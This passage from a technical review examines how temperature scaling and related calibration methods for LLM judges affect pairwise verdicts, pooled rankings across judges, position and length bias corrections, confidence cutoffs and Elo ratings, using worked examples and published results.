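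Suppose judge X assigns log-odds of +1 to A beating B, and judge Y assigns −0.8. Their probabilities for A are 0.731 and 0.310, which average to 0.521, so A wins. If X is overconfident and the developer scales X alone with T = 2, its probability falls to 0.622. The average is then 0.466 and B wins, although X still favors A and Y still favors B.

A temperature shared by two judges can't do this. Two probabilities average more than one half exactly when their log-odds add up to more than zero, and dividing both by T doesn't change the sign of the sum. With three or more probabilities, even a shared temperature can reverse the result. Suppose a judge answers under three prompts, with log-odds of 3, −1 and −1 for A over B:

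| Temperature | Probabilities for A | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953, 0.269, 0.269 | 0.497 |
| 2 | 0.818, 0.378, 0.378 | 0.524 |

The winner changes from B to A as T rises past about 1.04. As in the soft fit, low temperatures favour the item with more picks (B), and high temperatures favour the item with the higher total log-odds (A).

The same problem arises when developers average the outputs of several neural classifiers. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, warn that scaling the outputs before averaging can change the predicted class, whether the classifiers share one temperature or each have their own. Averaging first and then applying one temperature leaves the predicted class unchanged. In their experiments, this calibrated about as well as using a shared temperature before averaging.

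Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities keeps a shared temperature from changing the winner, but separate temperatures can still change it. For example, the mean of X's and Y's log-odds is +0.1 before the developer scales X and −0.15 afterwards, switching the winner.

Calibrating the average is also better for confidence. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that averaging calibrated models generally gives an underconfident result. Suppose two calibrated judges each give A a probability of 0.8, their errors are independent, and A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand. The odds multiply to 4 × 4 = 16, so A is better with probability 0.94, but the average is still 0.8. Raising the average to 0.94 takes a temperature of 0.5, even though neither judge needs correction alone.

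### When separate temperatures are harmless

Fitting one set of scores to several judges' probabilities is the same as averaging the probabilities first. Qian and colleagues prove this for the soft fit when every judge compares the same pairs. If the model gives i over j a probability of q, the K judges together contribute

Σ_k [ p_ij^(k) ln q + (1 − p_ij^(k)) ln(1 − q) ] = K [ p̄_ij ln q + (1 − p̄_ij) ln(1 − q) ]

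where p_ij^(k) is judge k's probability and p̄_ij is the average over judges. The scores therefore depend only on the averages, and scaling one judge can change their order.

Giving each judge its own temperature doesn't change the pooled ranking if every judge is consistent, all judges rank the items in the same order, and each compares every pair equally often. Each judge's total win probabilities then follow the shared order at any temperature, so the sums of these totals over judges follow it too. The judges don't have to agree on how far apart the items are.

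If some pairs are missing, this can fail even when the judges differ only in scale. Suppose items A, B, C and D have scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1 and 0. Judge X's log-odds are twice the score differences, and judge Y's are half of them. Both judges compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.752 (log-odds 1.11) for a gap of 1 and 0.863 (log-odds 1.84) for a gap of 2.1. The soft fit therefore puts A 2.21 above D, through C, but B only 1.84 above D, so it wrongly ranks A above B. Giving X its own temperature of T = 4 puts both judges on the same scale and corrects the ranking.

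### Which scales the comparisons can reveal

Suppose the judges share one set of scores but respond to score differences with different strengths:

log-odds_k(i,j) = γ_k (s_i − s_j)

The positive number γ_k is judge k's scale. As with one judge, the scores can absorb any overall scale, but the comparisons determine the ratios between judges' scales. If judge X gives log-odds of 2 for A over B and judge Y gives 0.5, then γ_X/γ_Y = 4, whatever the scores are.

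Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that the only other freedom is adding a constant to all scores, as long as at least two scores differ. If all scores were equal, every judge's log-odds would be zero regardless of its scale, so the scale could not be determined. They remove both freedoms by requiring the scores, and the logarithms of the γ_k, to each sum to zero.

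The requirement that γ_k be positive also matters because reversing the signs of all scores and all scales would reverse the ranking without changing the predicted comparisons. The data alone can't show whether the judges as a group prefer better or worse answers.

Without human labels, a developer can therefore learn that one judge is four times as sharp as another, but not how confident either judge should be.

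### How BT-σ estimates the scales

Qian and colleagues build these scales into the soft fit. Their model, BT-σ, gives judge k a discriminator σ_k, a positive number equal to 1/γ_k and not to be confused with the logistic function σ. It chooses the scores and discriminators that maximise

Σ_k Σ [ p_ij^(k) ln σ((s_i − s_j)/σ_k) + (1 − p_ij^(k)) ln(1 − σ((s_i − s_j)/σ_k)) ]

where the inner sum runs over the comparisons. A small σ_k means that the judge's probabilities respond strongly to differences between the shared scores.

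If every judge compares every pair equally often, the argument that the soft fit ranks items by total win probability also applies to BT-σ. It then ranks items by a weighted sum of their total win probabilities from each judge, with weight 1/σ_k for judge k.

Qian and colleagues describe BT-σ as an unsupervised form of calibration, which is a fair description of its effect on the judges' relative scales if the judges differ only in scale. In that case, dividing judge k's log-odds by T_k multiplies σ_k by T_k and leaves the scores unchanged, up to a common factor. BT-σ therefore gives the same ranking whether or not the developer calibrates the judges first.

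But a temperature depends on how often people agree with the judge, whereas the discriminator σ_k depends on how well the judge's probabilities follow scores that the judges themselves produced. Suppose all of a judge's log-odds double with no gain in accuracy. Its refitted temperature also doubles, which cancels the change. In BT-σ, σ_k halves if the model fits exactly, and the judge's win totals count twice as much relative to the others'. An overconfident judge can therefore gain influence under BT-σ that a temperature would remove.

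BT-σ also needs enough items to estimate the scales. When two judges disagree about the only two items, A and B, its ranking matches that of the more confident judge. If the log-odds are +1 from X and −0.8 from Y, BT-σ can't match both, because every σ_k is positive. The likelihood is highest when it matches X and σ_Y is infinite, so that Y has no influence. After scaling X to +0.5, BT-σ matches Y instead.

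### Results with eight judges

Qian and colleagues pooled the eight open models whose individual results appear earlier. They compared the ordinary soft fit with BT-σ and with a soft fit after temperature scaling, using a separate temperature for each judge and quality. The rank correlations with human scores, times 100, were:

| Dataset and quality | Soft fit | Separate temperatures | BT-σ |
|---|---|---|---|
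| SummEval, coherence | 53.94 | 56.21 | 57.38 |
| SummEval, consistency | 47.86 | 47.40 | 47.47 |
| SummEval, fluency | 42.69 | 41.88 | 42.99 |
| SummEval, relevance | 53.11 | 55.14 | 54.15 |
| Topical-Chat, coherency | 60.05 | 56.88 | 59.02 |
| Topical-Chat, continuity | 53.87 | 52.21 | 56.30 |
| Topical-Chat, engagingness | 61.87 | 63.86 | 63.49 |
| Topical-Chat, naturalness | 58.20 | 60.65 | 60.56 |

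The separate temperatures raised the correlation in four rows and lowered it in the other four, so they must have changed some rankings. The average correlation rose from 49.40 to 50.16 on SummEval and fell from 58.50 to 58.40 on Topical-Chat.

There was no separate development set, so the temperatures were fitted to human judgments of the same texts used for evaluation. The results are therefore a best case for calibration, but not necessarily for ranking, because the fit minimised expected calibration error rather than ranking error.

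BT-σ used no human labels and had higher averages, 50.50 on SummEval and 59.84 on Topical-Chat. It beat the soft fit in six of the eight rows and beat separate temperatures in five. The significance tests compare the new methods only with average win probabilities, so they don't show whether BT-σ's smaller lead over the soft fit is reliable.

Pooling didn't clearly beat the best judge either. On SummEval, Gemma-2-9B alone averaged 50.40 with the soft fit, almost the same as BT-σ with all eight judges. On Topical-Chat, it averaged 63.66 with the hard fit, higher than any method that pooled all eight judges. Without human labels, though, a developer might not know to choose Gemma.

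The discriminator σ_k reflects a judge's internal consistency more closely than its agreement with people. On SummEval, 1/σ_k had a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with how well each judge ranked summaries on its own, and 0.90 with one minus its cycle rate. On Topical-Chat, the figures were 0.67 and 0.93. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that σ_k can't distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

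A version of BT-σ that uses only the judges' picks did worse than BT-σ on SummEval, averaging 48.31, but slightly better on Topical-Chat, at 60.15. Because this version doesn't use the probabilities, applying separate temperatures beforehand can't change its ranking.

### What a low scale can mean

Xu and colleagues estimate γ_k from verdicts instead of probabilities. With ten judges and 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, the separate scales raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.9699 to 0.9955. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, with a score of 0.728 to Claude-v1's 0.725. Both scores had 95% confidence intervals from about 0.51 to 0.94, so it's unclear which model should rank first.

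Position bias can lower γ_k, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is poor. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that this happens even after averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders. Let D be the judge's probability of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its probability of picking the second. Position bias moves the judge to a flatter part of the logistic curve, where the slope is 1 − D² times its value at the centre. Averaging removes the preference for the first answer but keeps the smaller slope. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and its fitted scale is about 36% of its true scale.

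The observed reductions closely match this formula's predictions, with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale across 15 judges. On MT-Bench, Liu and colleagues found that adding a position term for each judge changed the ranking of six chatbots only by moving GPT-4 ahead of Claude-v1, which made it match the ranking from human votes.

Judges can also disagree about what makes an answer good, which no positive scale can represent. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one coding expert and two general judges. Answer A is correct but terse, and B is polished but has a fatal bug. The expert's log-odds for A over B are 0.5, and each general judge's are −1.75. The average probability for A is 0.306, so B wins. No temperature shared by all three judges changes the winner, but dividing only the general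 judges' log-odds by a temperature above about 7.1 would make A win.

Their model has a separate term for disagreements between the panel and the expert, so it can represent the panel preferring B while the expert prefers A. It doesn't determine whose preference should count. Separate temperatures do affect how much each preference counts, even if the developer only meant to correct confidence.

Human labels make it possible to correct for a judge that is usually wrong by reversing its verdicts. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) weights each judge by the log-odds of its accuracy on labelled comparisons. A judge that is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, and its reversed verdicts are as useful as those of a judge that is right 70% of the time. BT-σ can at most ignore such a judge, because its scales are positive.

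Li pools the verdicts and then calibrates the result. On RewardBench 2, a set of labelled preferences, all 174 judges together had a log-loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. Both figures are equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 0.99, so the larger pool's advantage might differ on harder comparisons.

### AGORA and scales for each criterion

*AGORA* (Ahn, late 2026) estimates a separate scale for each judge on each criterion, using ratings, such as 1 to 5, instead of comparisons. If θ is an item's unknown quality on one criterion, the chance that judge k rates it at least r is σ(α_k θ − b_kr). The scale α_k plays the same role as γ_k, and the thresholds b_kr allow for lenient and strict judges. *AGORA* assumes that quality has a variance of 1 on each criterion, which fixes the overall scale that comparisons leave undetermined. It also estimates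 how the criteria are correlated, so that ratings for relevance can inform the estimate of coherence.

A pairwise version allows a direct comparison with a Bradley-Terry model that has one scale per judge. Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges and derived the comparisons from their ratings. The average rank correlations with human ratings on the full datasets, which include the translation benchmark WMT22, were:

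| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.543 | 0.685 | 0.359 |
| One scale per judge | 0.557 | 0.700 | 0.349 |
| Pairwise AGORA | 0.558 | 0.705 | 0.363 |

Separate scales improved the ranking on two datasets and worsened it on the third. Pairwise AGORA did best on all three, but on SummEval it beat one scale per judge by only 0.001. Separate discriminators for each quality also added little to Qian and colleagues' model, raising its average from 50.50 to 50.64 on SummEval and from 59.84 to 60.04 on Topical-Chat.

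### Combining criteria into one ranking

A developer who wants a single ranking must combine the criteria, and separate temperatures then act as weights. If the judge's probabilities are consistent on each criterion, temperature scaling divides the scores for criterion c by T_c, so adding them up gives

total_i = Σ_c s_ic / T_c

Suppose summary A leads B by 1.2 logits in coherence and trails by 0.9 in fluency. Without scaling, A's total lead is 0.3. With T = 2 for coherence and T = 1.2 for fluency, A leads by 0.6 in coherence and trails by 0.75 in fluency, so B is ahead by 0.15 overall, even though the order on each criterion is unchanged. A shared temperature would have divided A's total lead by T, leaving A ahead.

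The SummEval and Topical-Chat results can't show this effect because they are averages of correlations that measure the ranking on each quality separately. Kargi and Salinas avoid it by fitting a single constant after averaging over the criteria.

If the developer has already decided how much each criterion should count, the temperatures shouldn't change those weights. When the probabilities are consistent, dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation before adding them removes the effect of temperature. Criterion c's temperature, T_c, divides both the scores and their standard deviation, so it cancels.

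If the aim is instead to predict which answer people prefer overall, the weights should come from their overall choices. A temperature fitted to coherence labels shows how well the judge's confidence predicts which summary people find more coherent, but it doesn't show how much they care about coherence. A logistic regression of overall choices on the log-odds for each criterion estimates the weights and the confidence together.

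## Errors that a temperature cannot correct

A temperature divides all log-odds by the same number, so it can only correct a judge whose confidence is consistently too high or too low. It does not correct the errors judges make that vary from one comparison to the next, or their bias towards some answers because of position or length.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence helps find errors only if it tends to be higher when the judge is right. Researchers call this property discrimination and usually measure it with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence does no better than chance at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones, and 1 means that every correct verdict has higher confidence than every incorrect one.

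A verdict with log-odds ℓ has a confidence of σ(|ℓ|) before scaling and σ(|ℓ|/T) after it. Dividing every ℓ by the same T changes neither the verdicts nor the order of their confidences, so the AUROC can't change.

One confidence measure can be better calibrated than another but worse at separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones. When Badshah and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, its written confidence had a lower ECE than its token probabilities (0.146 against 0.239), but its AUROC was about chance (0.497 against 0.658). A temperature could improve the calibration of the token probabilities without affecting their AUROC, but no temperature could make the written confidence distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes the same problem in judges that compare search results, whose confidence was almost identical for correct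 and incorrect verdicts.

Discrimination matters when a developer discards the comparisons that the judge is least sure about. The most confident half contains the same comparisons at every temperature, so its accuracy is also the same. A fixed cutoff of 0.9 keeps fewer comparisons after scaling with T = 2, but only because it then corresponds to an original confidence of 0.988.

Temperature scaling can make a confidence cutoff more meaningful. With Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, a cutoff of 0.9 on the original token probabilities kept 91% of the comparisons, and 25% of those were wrong. Badshah and colleagues instead average the probabilities from both answer orders and use labelled data to choose a cutoff that limits errors to 10% of the accepted verdicts. With this method, the same judge kept only 25% of the comparisons. Applying a temperature to the averaged probabilities would move the cutoff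 but keep the same comparisons.

### When the most confident verdicts are less accurate

Fathullah and Gales tested discrimination on SummEval by gradually removing the least confident comparisons and measuring the accuracy of the rest. Accuracy rose at first, as it should, but fell once only the most confident comparisons were left. The same happened when they sorted comparisons by the probability of reordering, which is the chance that two items belong in the opposite order according to the fitted scores.

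They suggest that this fault partly explains why the rank correlation often peaked and then declined before they reached the full set, when they added comparisons one at a time starting with the most uncertain. The comparisons they added last had the highest confidence, so errors among them could have lowered the correlation.

After temperature scaling, the same judge had an ECE of about 1%. An invented example shows how a low ECE can hide the fault:

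| Comparisons | Confidence | Judge right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60 | 300 | 0.60 |
| 450 | 0.80 | 378 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 39 | 0.78 |

The judge is right on 71.7% of all comparisons. Its accuracy rises to 83.4% when the 500 least confident comparisons are dropped, but is only 78% on the 50 most confident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.027 because the 50 comparisons with the largest gap between confidence and accuracy make up 5% of the total. Fitting a temperature by log-loss gives T = 1.00 because the judge's underconfidence at 0.80 offsets its overconfidence at 0.95.

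More flexible corrections have the same limit if they preserve the order of the confidences. The method that Giovannotti and Gammerman compare with temperature scaling uses isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. In this example, isotonic regression would assign a confidence of 0.834 to all 500 higher-confidence verdicts. The ECE would fall to zero, but the developer still couldn't tell that the 50 verdicts were less reliable than the other 450.

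Not every judge has this fault. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) found that raising the confidence cutoff from 0.7 to 0.95 increased the accuracy of pairwise verdicts from 78.66% to 86.69%, while keeping 38% of the comparisons. Jev was still overconfident, since its accuracy at the higher cutoff was below 95%. A temperature can reduce this kind of overconfidence.

### Position bias as an offset

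The simplest model of position bias adds a constant b to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. When i comes first, the log-odds of i over j are

s_i − s_j + b

and temperature scaling turns them into

(s_i − s_j)/T + b/T

The bias shrinks by the same factor as the score difference. Take B and C from the running example, with a score difference of 0.5, and suppose that b = 1:

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
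|---|---|---|
| B's probability when B comes first | 0.818 | 0.679 |
| C's probability when C comes first | 0.622 | 0.562 |
| Sum | 1.440 | 1.241 |

The sum moves closer to 1, so the bias looks milder. But the judge still picks whichever answer comes first, because b is still twice the score difference.

Estimating b along with the scores, as Fathullah and Gales do, avoids this if the comparisons contain enough information. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions for this. Showing one pair in both orders is enough if the comparisons connect all the items. The estimate fails if, for example, a developer compares new systems only with baselines and always shows the new system first. Adding b to every new system's score would then explain the results just as well as a position offset.

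Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of human preferences. In one test, they showed five order-sensitive judges almost every pair in one order only. A Bradley-Terry fit that ignored the order became much worse at predicting human choices, while fits with an offset for each judge remained stable. This test measured log-loss, not the ranking. A constant offset can't represent a bias that varies between pairs, and the part it misses can leave the log-odds inconsistent.

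### Averaging both orders

Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders also improves calibration. With Flan-T5 3B on SummEval, Fathullah and Gales found that averaging alone reduced the ECE considerably:

| Quality | One order | Both orders averaged | Averaged, then scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 9.80% | 2.83% | 2.58% |
| Consistency | 3.77% | 1.82% | 1.72% |
| Fluency | 9.87% | 4.84% | 1.08% |
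| Relevance | 11.86% | 6.20% | 1.07% |

For coherence, however, the lowest ECE (1.02%) came from applying a temperature without averaging, which leaves the position bias in place. A developer who chose the method with the lowest ECE would therefore keep verdicts that depend on answer order.

Unlike a temperature, averaging over the two presentation orders can change verdicts and the ranking of the confidences. It raised accuracy and AUROC in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset that Badshah and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.7% to 80.7%, and Qwen2.5-14B's AUROC on MT-Bench rose from 0.704 to 0.777. When the two orders give opposite verdicts, the average is closer to one half, so the judge is less confident in the comparisons where position matters most.

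The result also depends on whether the developer averages the probabilities from the two presentation orders before or after scaling. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, and the temperature T is 2. Averaging first gives 0.675, which scales to 0.590. Scaling first gives 0.813 and 0.449, which average to 0.631.

A wins whether the developer averages or scales first, because a shared temperature can't change the winner when only two probabilities are averaged. But scaling first can change which verdicts are the most confident. Suppose that in both orders the judge gives C a 0.68 probability of beating D, which scales to 0.593. The verdict for C is then more confident than the verdict for A if the developer averages first (0.593 against 0.590), but less confident if the developer scales first (0.593 against 0.631). Averaging first and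 then fitting the temperature to the averages avoids this problem.

Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.654 whether the developer scales before or after. If the bias is a constant offset b, it cancels and the average log-odds are exactly s_i − s_j. Cai and colleagues prove that averaging the probabilities keeps the right winner but pulls the result towards one half, and that the averages generally don't fit a Bradley-Terry model. For instance, with b = 2, the running example's log-odds of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5 become 0.45, 0.21 and 0.73, and the first two no longer add up to the third.

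Despite this inconsistency, a temperature can't change the ranking if the judge compares every pair equally often, because an item with a higher score still does better against every opponent. If some pairs are missing, the ranking may change. Averaging log-odds avoids the problem when the offset is constant, but gives more weight to extreme probabilities.

### Recalibrating with an intercept

Platt's correction also adds a constant, c, to the scaled log-odds. If the developer has already averaged both orders, i over j has log-odds of ℓ and j over i has −ℓ. After the correction, the two probabilities are

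σ(ℓ/T + c) and σ(−ℓ/T + c)

The corrected probabilities for i over j and j over i sum to one only if their log-odds are opposites, which requires c = 0. With T = 2 and c = 0.4, a tie gives each item a probability of 0.599 of beating the other. If ℓ = −0.5, the corrected log-odds are 0.15 for i over j and 0.65 for j over i, so whichever item the developer lists first wins.

An intercept can be useful before averaging, when i is always the answer the judge saw first. Setting c = −b/T then cancels the position bias, and the probabilities from the two orders sum to one. This can change verdicts, as intended. Mattei and Loureiro warn that corrections with intercepts can also lower accuracy by changing a classifier's predictions.

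### Offsets for length

Judges often prefer longer answers, which suggests subtracting an offset for length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, model the log-odds as

s_i − s_j + c(x_i − x_j) + b

where x_i measures the length of answer i. Adding 1 to c and subtracting x_i from every score leaves all the log-odds unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the judge favours long answers or the long answers are better. In 48 sets of comparisons from four judges, changing c and refitting the scores made no difference to the fit, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

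To estimate c, a developer has to add an assumption, such as that length and quality are unrelated. When the researchers built answers that met this assumption, the correction helped Llama-3.1-8B find 82% of the best five answers out of 30, up from 50%. On SummEval, where people rated longer summaries higher, the correction reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, a set of answers ranked by GPT-4, the share fell from 58% to 52%.

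*Play Favorites* (2025) also found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared once the analysis accounted for human scores. An offset for length would have removed real differences in quality in that study.

Human labels can separate the two explanations. Xu, Zeng and colleagues used such labels to fit a correction for length and format. On a subset of LLMBar in which the worse answer looks more attractive, the correction raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. They also suggest showing the judge a short and a long version of the same content, so that quality cancels and the comparison reveals c.

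Subtracting a length offset, c(x_i − x_j), changes the scores but keeps consistent log-odds consistent, because the offset is itself a difference between two item values. The developer must subtract it before scaling or divide it by T as well. Suppose A leads B by 1.2 and the length offset favours A by 0.8. Subtracting the offset first leaves A ahead by 0.4, or 0.2 after scaling with T = 2. Scaling first cuts A's lead to 0.6, and subtracting the full 0.8 then puts B ahead by 0.2.

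### Corrections that depend on the pair

Mattei and Loureiro mention several methods that choose a different temperature for each input, usually with a neural network. In pairwise judging, a positive temperature for each pair would keep the same winner in every pair but could still change the ranking. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2.2, 2 and 0, and a developer divides only the log-odds for A over C by 4. A's chance of beating C falls from 0.900 to 0.634, and the sum of its chances of beating B and C falls from 1.450 to 1.184, below B's total of 1.331. The soft fit then ranks B first, although A still beats both B and C.

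The risk is smaller if the temperature depends only on the question, because all answers to one question then share a temperature. Some questions will still influence a leaderboard more than others. Xu and colleagues, whose judge-aware framework estimates a scale for each judge, let these scales vary with question length. The ranking of 45 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.9996 and no model moving more than one place.

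*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tests a correction that can also change the winner. The method, CaLLM, takes the judge's written confidence and a numerical representation of how the two answers differ. It uses labelled preferences to learn where the judge is overconfident or underconfident, for instance when one answer is much longer or comes from the judge's own model family. Across five datasets, it raised the accuracy of Muse-Glimmer-30B by about 4.6 percentage points on average and reduced log-loss by about 24%. Its calibration errors were smaller than those of methods that apply one correction to all pairs in each of the 14 combinations of dataset and bias.

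The study provides good evidence for correcting individual verdicts but leaves rankings to future work. CaLLM doesn't require the probabilities for the two orders to sum to one, or the log-odds to add up across three items, so better verdicts could still come with less consistent probabilities. CaLLM also needs many labels. The gains were largest on the biggest datasets, and on MT-Bench, with 709 comparisons, it only matched the accuracy of the best alternative.

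A correction estimated from few human labels can make a good ranking worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to correct the win rates of five chatbots for the judge's errors. The correction can help because uncorrected judgments could put the chatbots in the wrong order. But GPT-4.1's uncorrected ranking was already largely right, and estimating the correction from limited labels added random error.

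### Averaging over prompts and models

Fathullah and Gales propose averaging over several prompts or judges to correct overconfidence, but leave testing this to future work. Such averaging can change verdicts and reorder confidences, as averaging over the two presentation orders does.

Related tests suggest that the benefit depends on the judge. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), combining eight judgments from the same model raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. Adding context to the prompt to anchor the scoring scale improved the accuracy of a single judgment by one to two points but made almost no difference when eight were combined. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) combined different models' ratings of debate speeches, which improved agreement with people by five points for a group of weaker judges but had no effect for stronger ones.

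Changing the prompt can also change position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured how much judgments differed between the two response orders, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference but sometimes increased the mean absolute difference, so it reduced extreme position bias more reliably than typical position bias. With GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval, by contrast, asking for reasoning reduced position bias, so developers need to test the effect on their own judge.

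Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the prompts or models share. If every judge adds 1 to the log-odds of the longer answer, the average of their log-odds contains the same error.

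## What changes when the order does not

Even when temperature scaling leaves the ranking unchanged, it changes the distances between the items' scores. This affects predicted win rates, decisions that depend on a cut-off, and estimates of how certain the ranking is.

Leaderboards usually show distances as Elo ratings. Kargi and Salinas convert a score s into a rating with

Elo = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) · s

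One unit of score is about 174 points, and a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The 1500 offset is arbitrary and cancels when we compare two ratings.

Suppose chatbots A and B have scores of 0.6 and −0.6. The gap of 1.2 equals 208 Elo points, and A should win 77% of their comparisons. With T = 2, the gap is 104 points, and A should win 65%. A is ahead either way, but a company deciding whether A is worth a higher price would want to know whether its users will prefer B 23% or 35% of the time.

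### Cut-offs for ties and human review

If a developer treats chatbots less than 150 points apart as tied, A and B count as different at T = 1 but tied at T = 2.

Developers can also declare ties in single comparisons. When Kargi and Salinas measure how often judges agree with people, they count a preference from 0.45 to 0.55 as a tie. This range covers log-odds from −0.20 to 0.20. After scaling with T = 2, the same range covers original log-odds from −0.40 to 0.40, so more comparisons become ties.

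Such a band can change the ranking even under a hard fit, which otherwise keeps the order. Suppose A and B are tied with each other and have these results against two other items:

| Comparison | Log-odds | Result at T = 1 | Result at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 0.3 | Win | Tie |
| A over D | 0.3 | Win | Tie |
| B over C | 1.0 | Win | Win |
| B over D | −0.1 | Tie | Tie |

If each tie counts as half a win, A leads by 2.5 to 2.0 at T = 1, but B leads by 2.0 to 1.5 at T = 2. Declaring the ties before scaling avoids this reversal.

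If verdicts are sent to a person whenever their confidence is below a fixed cut-off, the temperature affects which ones are sent. With a cut-off of 0.8, a verdict with a confidence of 0.9 stands at T = 1, but at T = 2 its confidence is 0.75 and a person has to check it. Sending a fixed share of the verdicts, such as the least confident tenth, avoids this dependence.

A simple way to aim for at most 10% errors is to accept only verdicts with a confidence above 0.9. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) uses this rule as a baseline and notes that it assumes perfect calibration. On MT-Bench, Badshah and colleagues found that 18% to 25% of the verdicts the rule accepted were wrong, depending on the judge. When they instead used labelled comparisons to choose a cut-off for the same token probabilities, the error rate was 10.2% to 12.4%.

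With a calibrated judge, the 0.9 rule is stricter than it needs to be, because most accepted verdicts have a confidence well above 0.9. If confidences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a cut-off of 0.9 accepts 20% of the verdicts, and 5% of those are wrong. A cut-off of 0.8 accepts twice as many, and still only 10% of them are wrong.

The method that Badshah and colleagues propose looks for the loosest cut-off at which the labelled comparisons satisfy

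errors − 0.1 × accepted verdicts ≤ −1

If the rule accepts 100 verdicts, at most nine can be wrong. The method kept the average error rate between 9.7% and 9.9% for all 12 combinations of judge and dataset. It needs no temperature, but its guarantee holds only if new comparisons resemble the labelled ones.

The same reasoning applies when low-confidence cases go to another model. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) starts with a cheap judge and moves to a stronger one when confidence falls below a threshold. Because the method fits a threshold for each judge, giving each judge its own temperature would not change which cases are escalated. If all judges shared one fixed threshold, the temperatures would affect how many cases reach the stronger judge.

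All these rules work best if higher confidence means a lower risk of error. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, warn that this relationship can fail when a judge chooses among many answers instead of two. They first narrow the answers to a shortlist, then apply a confidence rule to it.

### Elo ratings from calibrated probabilities

Kargi and Salinas tested whether calibrated probabilities give better distances. For each of their eight judges, they held out each of the 55 chatbots in turn and estimated its rating in four steps:

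1. Fit β (1/T) to the human votes between the other 54 chatbots, leaving out ties.
2. Use β to turn all the judge's grade differences into probabilities.
3. Fit scores for the 54 chatbots to these probabilities and freeze them.
4. Fit the held-out chatbot's score to its own comparisons with the 54.

The held-out chatbot's estimated rating was then compared with one based on human votes. No human vote on that chatbot affects the estimate. The frozen scores and the new score use the same β, which avoids the mismatch that can reorder items when a developer scales only the new comparisons.

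The table compares the results with those from hard labels, which record only a win, loss or tie. Errors are average distances from the human ratings, in Elo points:

| Judge | Error, hard labels | Error, calibrated | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.4 | 17.1 | +0.003 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 55.9 | 15.7 | −0.011 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.0 | 13.6 | +0.003 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4 | 14.4 | −0.002 |
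| Gemma4-E4B | 48.2 | 21.0 | +0.012 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.9 | 24.5 | +0.004 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.5 | 19.8 | +0.009 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.5 | 16.7 | +0.005 |

Calibration reduced the mean rating error from 45.9 to 17.9 points. Hard labels had spread the chatbots too far apart, rating the weakest quarter 61 points too low on average and the strongest quarter 40 points too high, which made the gap between them about 100 points too large. After calibration, the ratings were slightly too close together, and the gap was about 36 points too small.

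More comparisons don't remove the distortion. When the number of comparisons per chatbot rose from 5 to 200, the median judge's error fell from 123 to 47 points with hard labels and from 86 to 19 with calibrated probabilities.

Every rank correlation shifted slightly, so some chatbots must have changed places. With 55 chatbots, small moves barely affect the correlation. Swapping 27 separate pairs of neighbours in a perfect ranking would lower it by only 0.002.

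Calibrated probabilities affected the order more when comparisons were scarce. With only the Portuguese comparisons, the average rank correlation rose from 0.645 to 0.745, and with only the Persian ones, from 0.680 to 0.778. In English, which had far more data, it rose from 0.920 to 0.923.

When Kargi and Salinas replaced single judges' verdicts with the most common verdict among all eight, the rank correlation improved from 0.936 to 0.958, but the error grew from 47.6 to 56.0 points.

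On the French-language comparisons, calibration reduced two judges' errors but worsened their rankings. Qwen3.5-27B's error fell from 82.9 to 47.8 points, while its rank correlation fell from 0.845 to 0.660. Qwen3-32B's error fell from 62.4 to 49.7 points, and its rank correlation fell from 0.808 to 0.577. Moving all ratings towards the average can reduce the error even if the order gets worse, so a developer should check both the error and the rank correlation.

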